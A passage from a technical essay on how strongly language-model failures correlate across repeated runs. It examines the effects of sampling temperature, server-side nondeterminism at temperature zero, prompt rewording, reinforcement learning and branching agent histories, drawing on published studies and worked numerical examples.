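We can learn little about individual tasks from a rough value of ρ. A task that fails 5% of the time passes five runs in a row with probability 0.95⁵, or 77%, so five passes hardly distinguish it from a task that never fails. The chance of seeing at least one failure is 92% over 50 runs and doesn't reach 95% until 59 runs. So the 79.7% of problems with five identical results in Zhou and colleagues' study need not have failure probabilities of exactly 0 or 1.

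The same uncertainty affects tasks that a model seems unable to do. Stump and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 4.7 on each of their maths questions 20 times. It solved 44 questions at least once, but solved 19 of those in only one to three of the 20 runs. With only a few runs, many of these 19 would have seemed impossible for the model.

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, looked for unsafe answers in the same way. They ran two small open models on 5,694 prompts, first five times per prompt and then 150 times per prompt in a separate test. The average rate of unsafe answers was about 7.5% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.63% for Gemma 3n E4B in both tests. But of the prompts that produced no unsafe answers in the first test, 16.0% produced at least one in the second for Qwen and 3.8% for Gemma.

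Automated grading errors may account for some of these late failures. The automated grade matched a human's on 80% of 200 checked answers, and a grader that occasionally errs at random is much more likely to flag a prompt wrongly at least once in 150 runs than in five.

Even so, the failures were far from independent across prompts. In the first test, Gemma's 0.63% failure rate amounts to about 179 unsafe answers, all from 84 prompts. These prompts failed an average of 2.1 times in five runs. If one run on a prompt failed, another run on it therefore had at least a 28% chance of failing, about 45 times the average rate. For Qwen, the chance was at least 44%. Both figures are minimums because prompts that fail more often account for more of the failures.

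### Newer models and rare, severe failures

There is little comparable data on the newest models. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved*, ran several current models three times on 25 solvable mechanics problems. GPT-6 Astra solved every problem in all three runs, so it had no failures to correlate. GPT-6 Sol solved 24 problems at least once but only 16 in all three runs. Its ρ was between 0.15 and 0.44, depending on how many of the eight mixed problems it failed twice rather than once. This is lower than in Zhou and colleagues' study, but 25 problems are too few to show that newer models' failures are less correlated.

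*BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) tested how well models reason about laboratory procedures and awarded partial credit. Taking the best of ten attempts recovered 39.5% of the credit that Claude Opus 5 missed on a typical single attempt, but only about 20% to 22% for three GPT-5.6 models, so most of the missing credit was not recovered even with ten attempts. Agents show a similar pattern. In *FinancialAuditBench*, by Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026), the best agent passed 69% of single attempts and passed all eight attempts on 44% of tasks. If its failures had been independent, it would have passed all eight on only 5% of tasks.

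For rare failures, the available evidence comes from weaker models or measures something else. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) varied the names and numbers in simple maths problems and found failure rates of around one in a thousand for a small maths model. Changing the names made little difference, but the failures were concentrated on a few numbers. A model with a very low average failure rate can therefore still fail much more often on a few inputs.

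*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) includes two frontier models. It estimates the probability of an extremely long answer across a range of prompts, not the probability that the same prompt will produce one again.

No published study appears to have measured ρ for rare, severe failures in a current frontier model. Such a study would need to find inputs that cause these failures and then run the model many times on each input.

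## What temperature changes

Each measured value of ρ is specific to the temperature used. Zhou and colleagues mostly used 0.3. The same models might well have shown a lower ρ on the same problems at 1.0, because temperature changes how much a copy's random draws affect its answer.

To apply a temperature T, the sampler raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

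p_T(token) = p(token)^(1/T) / (sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens)

Here p is the probability at T = 1. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) gives the same rule in terms of the network's raw scores, which the sampler divides by T before converting them to probabilities. In the Australian example, "Canberra" has a probability of 70% at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and 54% at T = 2.

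Suppose one token decides whether an answer is right, and the model has only two candidates for it. On half of the inputs it gives the wrong token a probability of 0.3, and on the other half 0.7. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so 0.3 and 0.7 become 0.09 and 0.49, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.155 and 0.845.

| Temperature | Failure probability on the easier half | Failure probability on the harder half | Average failure rate, q | ρ | Two runs both fail | At least one of five succeeds (pass@5) |
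|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0% | 100% | 50% | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 15.5% | 84.5% | 50% | 0.48 | 36.9% | 78.5% |
| 1 | 30% | 70% | 50% | 0.16 | 29.0% | 91.5% |
| 2 | 39.6% | 60.4% | 50% | 0.04 | 26.1% | 95.5% |

The average is the same at every temperature because the two halves mirror each other, so a gain on one cancels a loss on the other. Someone who can check answers and keep the best of five would still do far better at T = 2 than at T = 0.5, but a tester who recorded only the average would miss this difference.

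At T = 0.3, ρ in this example is 0.79. This is close to Zhou and colleagues' median of 0.74, but only by coincidence, because a real program depends on many tokens. Their low temperature may still have contributed to the high values they found.

### When a higher temperature adds failures

Most useful models are right more often than they are wrong. Suppose a model gives the wrong token a probability of 0.1 on 90% of inputs and 0.7 on the other 10%.

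| Temperature | Average failure rate, q | ρ | Two runs both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 10.0% | 1 | 10.0% |
| 0.5 | 9.5% | 0.72 | 7.2% |
| 1 | 16.0% | 0.24 | 5.8% |
| 2 | 28.5% | 0.06 | 9.3% |

At T = 2 the failures are almost independent, but they are so common that two runs both fail more often than at T = 1. A low ρ is of little use if it results from the model failing more often on easy inputs.

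Raising the temperature harms long answers more than short ones. Suppose that at T = 1, each token in a 200-token answer has a 0.1% chance of being a fatal mistake. The answer is then right 82% of the time. If each token has only one wrong alternative, T = 2 raises the chance of a mistake to 3.1% per token, and the whole answer is right only 0.2% of the time. A real model can sometimes correct a mistake, but it also has many thousands of wrong tokens available at each step, which makes mistakes at T = 2 more likely than in this example.

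Temperature also can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. It never changes how the tokens rank by probability, so in the two-token example a wrong token that leads at T = 1 still has more than a 50% chance at any higher temperature. If a model has no information about a four-digit code, it might give all ten digits equal probability at each position. Those probabilities stay equal when raised to any power, so the chance of getting the code right is 1 in 10,000 at every temperature. A higher temperature helps only if the model already gives the right answer some probability but gives a wrong answer more.

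### Why answers vary at temperature zero

The formula divides by T, so it is undefined at T = 0. By convention, the sampler then always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. In theory, all copies would write the same answer to the same input, so p(x) would be 0 or 1 for every input and retrying would not help.

In practice, services that run language models return varying answers even at temperature zero. Atil and colleagues gave five models eight sets of multiple-choice questions ten times each, with the temperature at zero and the seed fixed. On 100 college maths questions, with worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o was right all ten times on 44 questions, wrong all ten times on 12, and sometimes right on the other 44. If its mean accuracy was close to its median of 69%, ρ was between about 0.4 and 0.8. On a set of logic puzzles, however, GPT-4o answered 249 of 250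 correctly every time.

Atil and colleagues could only guess at the cause, because other companies ran the models. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, identifies rounding as the cause. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the total can depend on the order of the additions. In an extreme example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

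The order of addition depends on how busy the server is. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and its software divides the work among processors in whatever way is fastest for a batch of that size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. When a request is alone, one processor adds the first two numbers, another adds the last two, and the software combines the results. When four requests arrive together, a single processor adds all four of a request's numbers in turn. Thinking Machines Lab points out that the server would produce the same results if it received exactly the same batch again. But users can't control what other people send, so the result looks random to them.

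These rounding differences are usually far too small to change the answer. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that they matter only when several candidate tokens have significant probabilities. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two runs that had the same question and identical text up to one word. For that word, the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore picked a different word in each run, and every later word depended on a different preceding text.

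Thinking Machines Lab sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. Immediately after that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the lab switched to slower routines that always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

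Answers can differ in wording and still have the same outcome, as with the two birthplaces, which are both correct. In Atil and colleagues' navigation puzzles, GPT-4o wrote exactly the same text in all ten runs on only 46% of questions but gave the same final answer on 99.6%. Longer answers varied more, as expected if each token is another chance for a near-tie.

Small reasoning models, which write long chains of working, show larger effects. Yuan and colleagues ran one with greedy decoding on the AIME 2024 maths competition, using twelve combinations of batch size, number of processors and processor type. Across these combinations, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points with a common 16-bit number format and zero with a more precise 32-bit format. AIME has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three problems.

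Besides batch size, prompt caching can change the arithmetic, even if requests arrive one at a time (*Same Request, Different Answer*, 2026). Providers may also send successive requests to different machines. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1's token probabilities, which are computed before sampling, varied over two weeks between identical requests with the one-letter prompt "x".

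### Whether copies in the same batch vary independently

At temperature zero, a model's output varies with conditions on the server instead of random draws. Suppose the model fails on an input in 30% of those conditions. If two copies run at unrelated times, both fail 9% of the time. If they always run under the same conditions and respond in the same way, both fail 30% of the time.

Copies that share a batch are probably close to the second case. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) observe in *LLM-42* that most of the routines involved process a request the same way wherever it sits in a batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. Two identical requests that go through every step together should therefore get the same rounding errors and choose the same tokens. Exceptions include some methods of adding up results from several processors, where the order of addition depends on a request's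 position in the batch.

This follows from how the routines work, and an experiment on identical copies could confirm it. The Feynman test doesn't settle the matter, because Thinking Machines Lab does not report which of the 1,000 requests shared a batch. Atil and colleagues' results weakly suggest that conditions on the server affect many answers at once. They ran two models 20 times on the maths questions. The scores should roughly follow a bell curve if each of the 100 questions varied separately, and they did not. But 20 scores are too few to show the shape of the curve reliably.

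Two requests sent a few seconds apart fall between these cases. The server may be about equally busy for both, but the batch changes as other requests arrive and finish, so the two are unlikely to share every step of a long answer.

The problem mostly disappears at higher temperatures, as long as each copy draws its own random numbers. In Yuan and colleagues' example, rounding lowered the probability of "know" by about three percentage points. At T = 1, a copy would choose the word slightly less often as a result, whereas with greedy decoding the probability of choosing it drops from 100% to zero.

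Operators can also remove the variation, but doing so slows the system. Gond and colleagues served eleven requests at once with the SGLang program and asked for reproducible output on one of them. Total speed fell by 56% because the whole batch had to use the slower routines. Their own system checks only the requests that need reproducible output, while Zhao and colleagues' system fills out each batch to a fixed size to keep most of the fast routines. At temperature zero, systems like these make copies identical. That helps engineers reproduce a fault, but it also means a second copy can never catch the first one's mistake.

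### Experiments that vary the temperature

In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) repeatedly sent the same safety-related prompts to language models at several temperatures. In a preliminary test, the small open model Gemma 3N E4B failed 5.5% of the time at temperature zero, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. A companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, reports the same figures, apparently from the same data, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

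In the main test, which used about 90 different prompts and temperatures from zero to 0.8, the failure rates of Gemma, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 7B changed little. The failure rate of GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, fell from about 8% to 3% as the temperature rose. Broadwater counted incoherent text as a failure, and most of this model's failures at temperature zero were of that kind. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which greedy decoding often produced repetitive, degenerate text. A little randomness may have prevented such repetition, making the model more coherent rather than more cautious.

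Temperature may still have affected which runs failed together, even though these averages are flat. As in the two-token example, ρ could have changed considerably while the average stayed the same. Checking this would require comparing the failure rates of individual prompts at each temperature.

Two studies of maths, programming and reasoning problems look at individual questions. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) drew 1,024 answers per question at each of twelve temperatures from four small Qwen models. Average accuracy was nearly the same at every temperature, but the models answered some hard questions correctly only at particular temperatures. On AIME 2025, a model with four billion parameters solved 60% of problems at least once at T = 0.6, and 73% at least once across all temperatures.

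Using twelve temperatures also meant twelve times as many attempts, which would raise the total even if temperature had no effect. Wu and colleagues therefore drew 13,312 answers per question at a single temperature. This produced some new correct answers, but GPT-5 checked their reasoning and classified them as lucky guesses. Some questions remained unsolved at every temperature, as expected if the model lacked the necessary knowledge or skill.

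The evidence on individual questions is weaker. On one problem, the model found the right solution twice in 1,024 attempts at T = 0.7 and never at T = 0.9. If the true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, the model would still fail every attempt at T = 0.9 14% of the time.

Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured the success rate on each question more finely, typically with 1,500 answers at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. They found that on some questions the model is always right near temperature zero and gets worse as the temperature rises. On the others it is always wrong near zero, improves up to some best temperature, and then gets worse. Many questions in the second group need only a slight rise above zero, because the right answer was almost as likely as the model's top answer. Since every p(x) is 0 or 1 near temperature zero, ρ starts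 at 1 and must fall as soon as the temperature is high enough for some questions to produce mixed results. This fits Wang's finding that sampling mattered more at the higher of two temperatures.

If different questions have different best temperatures, one might run copies at several temperatures to make their failures less alike. For two copies at temperatures T₁ and T₂, with average failure rates q₁ and q₂,

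P(both fail) = q₁q₂ + Cov(p_T₁(x), p_T₂(x))

Running the copies at different temperatures replaces a variance in question difficulty with a covariance, as happens when software teams use different methods. This helps most when different questions are hard at each temperature.

Orly and colleagues found that splitting attempts between temperatures usually brings only a small gain. They consider two questions, each of which the model solves with probability P_E at that question's best temperature and almost never at the other's. At a compromise temperature, it solves each with probability P_C. If K attempts at each question are split equally between the two best temperatures, the question stays unsolved with probability about e^(−P_E·K/2). If all K are made at the compromise temperature, that probability is about e^(−P_C·K). Splitting is therefore better only if P_E is more than twice P_C.

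For example, suppose each question has a 2% chance of being solved per attempt at its best temperature and a 1.5% chance at the compromise temperature. Fifty attempts at the best temperature solve it 64% of the time, but a hundred at the compromise temperature solve it 78% of the time. In Orly and colleagues' data, the temperatures that suit different questions overlap enough for one well-chosen temperature to capture most of the benefit. The best choice depends on the number of attempts, and *CarBoN* (2025) likewise found that the best temperature is higher for harder problems and larger numbers of attempts. Wu and colleagues and Orly and colleagues both used models with at most about 20 billion parameters, so the size of the gain may differ for the largest current models.

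### Training that concentrates a model's outputs

Temperature acts on probabilities that training has already shaped. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This can push the failure probability towards zero on questions the model usually gets right. If the model never gets a question right, there is no correct answer to reward, so the failure probability may stay at 1. If the grader rewards a wrong answer, training can make that mistake almost certain.

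Suppose a model fails half the time on 90% of questions and always fails on the remaining 10%. Training cuts its failure rate on the first group to 10% and leaves the second group's rate unchanged. The average failure rate falls from 55% to 19%, while ρ rises from 0.09 to 0.47. Two copies both fail on 11% of questions instead of 33%, but more than half of the model's failures now come from questions it always fails, where retrying doesn't help.

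Wu and colleagues' results partly support this picture. They compared a Qwen model with a version that had undergone further reinforcement learning, using 128 answers per question on AIME 2025. The trained version was clearly ahead on the first attempt, but its lead narrowed with more attempts, as one would expect if training mainly made the model more likely to give answers it could already find. They ran the trained version at T = 1.4, as its developers advised. Most models' probabilities would be fairly flat at that temperature, so the advice also suggests that training had concentrated this model's probabilities.

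However, the original model never quite matched the trained version at any single temperature. When Wu and colleagues combined the original's answers from all temperatures, it failed on three questions, as did the trained version. Two of the three were the same, but only the trained version solved question 28, and only the original solved question 13. With 30 questions and one pair of models, a difference of one question each way could easily be luck. Wu and colleagues also describe a wider dispute over whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities. One side holds that an untrained model can match or overtake a trained one given enough attempts, and the other holds that many of the untrained model's late successes are guesses.

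Yuan and colleagues found that the two most likely tokens in reasoning models, too, often had nearly equal probabilities, which is why rounding affected these models so much. The models had been trained on the outputs of a larger model that had undergone reinforcement learning, so this is indirect evidence about the effects of reinforcement learning itself. Near-ties between tokens also may not change the final answer, because a model can reach the same answer in many ways. Hägele and colleagues found that errors were less consistent on questions that needed longer reasoning, which also suggests that training for reasoning doesn't push every p(x) to 0 or 1.

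None of these comparisons measured ρ before and after training. That would require running both versions repeatedly on the same questions, at the same temperature and again at each version's recommended temperature, because a change in temperature could hide or exaggerate the effect of training.

Users can't change the temperature of some models, such as Claude Opus 4.7, so they have to accept whatever spread of answers the provider has chosen. They can still measure ρ by repeating runs, but to change it they have to change the input or the model.

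## What rewording the prompt changes

A user can reword a failed request before resending it. A lawyer who asked a model to "summarise this contract" might try "list the main points of this agreement" instead, and the new wording may have a different failure probability.

### Variation between tasks, wordings and runs

When every task has only one wording, the input variance combines the effects of the task and the wording. To separate them, let p(t, w) be the failure probability of task t in wording w, and let p̄(t) be its mean over the wordings that people might reasonably use. The variance of a single outcome is then the sum of three parts:

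q(1 − q) = T + W + S

T is the variance of p̄(t) between tasks. W is the variance of p(t, w) between wordings of the same task, averaged over tasks. S is the sampling variance between runs on the same wording.

Two runs with the same task and wording both fail with probability q² + T + W. If each run gets a separately chosen wording, the runs share only the task. On task t, each then fails with probability p̄(t), and both fail with probability p̄(t)². Averaged over tasks, this is q² + T, so the covariance between the runs drops from T + W to T.

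Suppose a model fails 20% of the time on average, with its failures spread over tasks as follows:

| Share of tasks | How the model fails | Two runs on the same wording both fail | Two runs on different wordings both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Always | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | Always on half of the wordings, never on the rest | 50% | 25% |
| 10% | Half the time on every wording | 25% | 25% |
| 70% | Never | 0% | 0% |
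| All tasks | 20% of the time | 17.5% | 15% |

After one failure, a second run with the same wording succeeds 12.5% of the time. A run with new wording succeeds 25% of the time, still far below the 80% expected if failures were independent. The improvement comes entirely from the tasks in the second row.

When all k runs use the same wording, differences between wordings lower pass@k, the chance that at least one run succeeds, and raise pass^k, the chance that every run succeeds, as any variation between inputs does. Giving each run its own wording removes this effect. So if the average failure rate stays the same, varying the wording must raise pass@k and lower pass^k. An experiment is needed only to find out by how much.

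### Separating the effect of wording from chance

Counting how often answers change with the wording isn't enough to measure W, because some answers would have changed anyway. For example, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that models gave more distinct answers as the number of paraphrases of a question grew, but more attempts with the same wording can also produce more distinct answers.

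The same problem affects a larger study, *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026). They altered benchmark questions with typos, padding characters, added context and paraphrases, and measured the share of variance in correctness that occurred within a question. This share was roughly half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. But they ran each version only once, so these figures combine W and S. Romanou and colleagues therefore treat them as upper limits on the effect of the alterations.

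A controlled study by Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, separates the effect of rewording from sampling randomness by running each wording more than once. They asked GPT-4.1-mini to rephrase benchmark questions without changing the meaning. Some instructions asked for a different structure, such as reordered clauses or a switch between active and passive voice, and others asked for a different style, such as formal, casual or polite. They discarded any rewording that shared more than 80% of its words with the original.

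Each remaining candidate paraphrase then had to pass two tests of meaning. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini judged whether it posed the same question as the original, carried the same assumptions and allowed the same answer. A smaller model checked whether each version logically implied the other. This catches a paraphrase that drops a condition, because the more specific version would imply the vaguer one but not the reverse.

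For the controlled study, Faghih and colleagues took 150 short factual questions from SimpleQA, 102 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and 150 school maths problems from GSM8K. They asked GPT-4.1-Mini, GPT-4o, Qwen-3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B each question in seven wordings, five times per wording, at a temperature of 0.7.

In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers to different wordings of the prompt were more likely to differ in correctness than two answers to the same wording. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on SimpleQA, where it answered only about 1% of questions correctly. At that accuracy, only about 2% of pairs of answers would differ in correctness even if the model's failures were fully independent.

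Trying five different wordings once each, instead of one wording five times, raised the chance of at least one success by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points and lowered the chance that all five attempts succeeded by 0.5 to 11.3 points. These two measures correspond to pass@5 and pass^5, but with varied wordings. Testing a model by repeating one prompt therefore underestimates how often it can succeed for someone who rephrases the request and checks the answers, and overestimates how consistently it succeeds for users who each word the request differently.

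### How much of the variation comes from wording

On TruthfulQA, two answers from Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time with the same wording and 17.2% of the time with different wordings. Two runs on one wording disagree with probability 2S, and two runs on different wordings disagree with probability 2(S + W). This gives

S ≈ 0.066/2 = 0.033

S + W ≈ 0.172/2 = 0.086

W ≈ 0.086 − 0.033 = 0.053

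Wording therefore accounts for about 0.053/0.086, or three fifths, of the variation within a question. This figure is approximate because it treats the seven wordings as random draws from all the ways people might phrase the question, and it comes from only 102 questions. S also includes any random grading errors.

Suppose the model gets half of its answers wrong, which is close to the median for the 21 models that Faghih and colleagues tested on TruthfulQA (49.3% correct on the original questions). The total variance is then 0.25, so T is about 0.164. When two copies get the same wording, the correlation between them is 0.87 and both fail 46.7% of the time. When they get different wordings, the correlation is 0.66 and both fail 41.4% of the time. If their failures were independent, both would fail 25% of the time. Most of the dependence between the copies comes from the question itself.

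The three-fifths share also depends on temperature. If the two halves in the earlier example, with wrong-token probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, were two wordings of one task, wording would account for 16% of the variation within the task at a temperature of 1 and nearly all of it close to zero. Faghih and colleagues found a similar pattern with greedy decoding, where repeated runs of one wording differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases and different wordings differed in up to 16.4%. The repeated runs used a separate sample of questions, so this comparison is less exact than the one at a temperature of 0.7.

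Another study suggests that the share of disagreement due to wording varies widely between models. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on a task about the relations "front" and "behind". GPT-5 gave the same answer 93.7% of the time when the same prompt was repeated, but 85.7% of the time when the second prompt was an equivalent version. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 96.4% and 87.9%. Agreement fell by 6 to 11 points in all six models. By the same calculation as for Qwen-3 8B, wording explains about 56% of GPT-5's disagreement and 70% of GPT-4.1's, but only 18% of Qwen3.5-9B's, because that model often gave different answers to identical prompts. These shares assume that answers to the equivalent version vary as much between runs as answers to the original, but the study did not repeat the equivalent version.

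Rewording also affects models that act as judges. *JudgeSense* (2026) reports that, on every task tested, rewording the prompt made judges' verdicts less consistent than rerunning the same prompt did. One judge gave conflicting verdicts on more than a fifth of identical prompts, so a study of wording that used this judge without repeated runs would attribute much of the judge's own inconsistency to the wording.

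A benchmark's average score can hide these effects. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) varied the prompt used with MMLU questions. Average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four versions, and prompt wording explained just 2.7% of the variance of the average score. A wording that helps on some questions and hurts on others has little effect on an average over hundreds of questions, but it can still affect whether two copies fail together on one of them.

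### Paraphrases and prompts that ask for something else

Studies of "prompt sensitivity" often mix paraphrases with prompts that change the request. Telling a model to avoid clichés, for example, adds an instruction, so a better result doesn't show that the model is sensitive to phrasing. Messing requires versions of a prompt to keep the same task or grading rules, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and method of scoring.

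The distinction matters a great deal in an experiment by Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. They asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle, with ten different prompts and 100 runs per prompt. An automated scorer rated the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5, and the researchers also counted how many ideas each answer contained. The variance split differently for the two measures:

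| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Combination of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated runs | 10.6% | 33.7% |

Copies of one model don't differ in the second row, so we can leave it out. The prompt and its interaction with the model then account for about 82% of the remaining variance in originality, but only 31% in the number of ideas. The same answers can therefore make wording look more or less important than sampling, depending on what the experimenter scores. The two measures may differ partly because each originality score is an average over all the ideas in an answer, often dozens, so chance differences between ideas partly cancel out.

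Most of the prompt effect on originality came from prompts that changed the request. One told the model that it was the most creative person on the planet, another urged it to "be bold, be weird, be clever", and a third told it to avoid generic ideas. Their average scores ranged from 3.81 to 3.89, compared with 3.49 for the plain request. Four minor variations, including a rewording and a version full of typos, averaged between 3.48 and 3.63, which Haase and colleagues considered about level with the plain request. The variance between average scores across the plain request and these four variations is about a seventh of the variance across all ten prompts. The highest-scoring minor variation asked for ideas that "go beyond typical uses", so even that rewording may have changed the request slightly.

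*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) compared how much answers to survey questions about values vary with sampling and with changes to the prompt. Twelve models answered ten questions, such as one asking them to rate how justifiable abortion is from 1 to 10. The researchers ran one prompt with ten random seeds, then used 30 introductions that varied the tone and the description of the respondent. For 49 of the 117 combinations of model and question with usable answers, the sum of the two kinds of variation exceeded the spread between models.

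The study's figures can't show whether answers vary more between seeds or between introductions. The study kept each survey question fixed and changed only the introduction, and a model told to answer as "a world citizen" may have good reason to answer differently from one told to answer as "an average person". The open models also ran at a temperature of 1 when the seed varied but at zero when the introduction varied. At zero, a new introduction changes the answer only if it changes which answer is most likely. Qwen2.5-3B gave the same rating for the importance of God under all 30 introductions, yet its ratings varied between seeds. For the commercial models, the true variation between seeds is at least as large as the measured variation, which for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was zero by design.

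Comparing a prompt change with ordinary paraphrases is a better test of whether it matters than comparing it with repeated runs of the original, because a difference that exceeds sampling noise may be no larger than the effect of any rewording. *Compared to What?* (2026) reports 14 cases in which the effect of a targeted edit stood out from repeated runs of the original prompt. In 12 of these, the effect did not stand out from that of paraphrases. The two tests used different statistics, which may also have contributed to the different results.

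### Whether a paraphrase is still the same task

One objection to all this evidence is that some paraphrases may change the question without anyone noticing. For example, a correct answer to "Who won the award?" may be wrong for "Who received the award first?" W would then include real differences between tasks.

Faghih and colleagues had five people check 1,072 pairs of wordings from the three benchmarks in the controlled study. Their judgments matched the automatic filter's on 96.9% to 98.0% of pairs, depending on the benchmark. These percentages don't measure how often two people would agree with each other.

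Faulty paraphrases can't explain the whole result for Qwen-3 8B, even under pessimistic assumptions. The match on TruthfulQA was 98.0%. If the other 2% of wordings all changed the question's meaning, at most about 4% of pairs of wordings would include a faulty one. Even if the answers in every such pair differed in correctness, answers to the remaining pairs would still differ 13.8% of the time, more than twice the 6.6% for repeated runs. This assumes that the pairs people checked were typical of those in the controlled study.

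Nguyen and Ahmad describe a case in which the objection does hold. One model kept refusing to answer "How important is God in your life?", so they asked about "the role of God" instead. That version had the noisiest answers of the ten questions. When they restored the original wording, the question dropped to sixth noisiest. Paraphrases chosen to get around a refusal are especially suspect, because the test partly measures whether the model will answer.

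A paraphrase can also make the task easier or harder without changing its meaning. W is meant to capture such differences, but they can also change the average failure rate. Romanou and colleagues found that paraphrases written by GPT-4o had little effect on average accuracy for most models, although GPT-5 lost 5.7 points under the worst type of paraphrase. They suggest that a language model may make questions easier by standardising the language. When Faghih and colleagues compared larger and smaller models on GSM8K, the smaller ones averaged 88.0% on the original wording and 85.7% across all wordings, so those paraphrases were slightly harder. Rewording a request may therefore raise the failure rate, which would offset some of the benefit of a lower correlation, as can happen with a higher temperature.

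Clean paraphrases probably understate how much real requests vary. In Romanou and colleagues' tests, typos and other changes to individual words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by about 6.5 points, compared with 0.4 points for paraphrases. Faghih and colleagues also acknowledge that their wordings are not a sample of what users write.

### Failures that survive rewording

In their main experiment, Faghih and colleagues tested about 20 models per benchmark with greedy decoding, typically using seven to ten wordings per question. With the right paraphrase, the median model could correctly answer 64% of the GSM8K questions it had failed in the original wording. It answered only 28% of them correctly in most wordings, so a single rewording would often fail again. On a test of tool use, the figures were 35% and 9%.

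Rewording can also turn correct answers into wrong ones. Of the GSM8K questions that the median model answered correctly in the original wording, it got 18% wrong in at least one other wording. On TruthfulQA, the figure was 65%.

The remaining failures, 36% of the median model's original failures on GSM8K and 65% on the tool-use test, occurred in every wording tested. On SimpleQA, the median model failed 93.5% of all questions in every wording, presumably because rewording a question can't supply a fact the model never learned.

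## What an agent's context changes

An agent changes its own input as it works, without anyone deliberately rewording the request. When a coding agent opens a file, the file's text is added to what the agent has already read and written, and the model uses this longer input to choose its next action. The text that accumulates during the run is the agent's context.

Random differences during a run make copies' outcomes less alike. For example, if two copies start with the same input but one happens to open a different file, they work from different text from then on. But copies can also keep encountering the same material, such as a misleading comment in the code, a broken tool, or notes that one of them left for the others, which makes their outcomes more alike.

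### When copies branch from a common history

If each copy has its own files and tools, two copies that start on the same input x fail independently given x, however far apart they drift later. The earlier proof still applies if the list U includes the random draws from every step and any chance variation in the tools. Drift matters only through p(x), which averages over all the histories a run from x might take.

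Copies can also start partway through. For example, a user might let an agent explore a codebase for ten minutes, then launch two copies that both continue from that point. Let h be the history so far, meaning the original input and everything the agent has since written and read, and let p(h) be the share of runs that would fail if continued from h. Two copies that branch at h both fail with probability p(h)². Averaged over the histories that could have occurred,

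P(both fail) = q² + Var(p(h))

This variance is larger when the copies branch later. The failure probability before a step is the mean of the failure probabilities that could follow it, so each step either spreads the values of p(h) further apart or leaves them unchanged. At the start of a run, Var(p(h)) is the input variance, Var(p). At the end, every p(h) is 0 or 1 and the variance is q(1 − q). The correlation between two copies therefore rises from ρ if they branch at the start to 1 if they branch once the outcome is settled.

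Suppose an agent has to fix a bug, and it picks the right file to edit 80% of the time. It fails 10% of the time when it picks the right file and 90% of the time when it picks the wrong one. Its overall failure rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 26%.

| Where the two copies branch | Both fail | Second copy fails, given that the first failed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the choice of file | 6.8% | 26% |
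| After the choice of file | 17% | 65% |
| After the fix | 26% | 100% |

More than two thirds of the failures come from runs in which the agent picked the wrong file. A copy that branches from such a run after the choice inherits the mistake, while one that starts from the beginning can pick again.

Typing "try again" below a failed answer is a different case, because the failed attempt is now part of the input. The failure probability for this new input may be lower if the agent can learn from an error message, or higher if it builds on its earlier mistake.

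### How soon runs diverge

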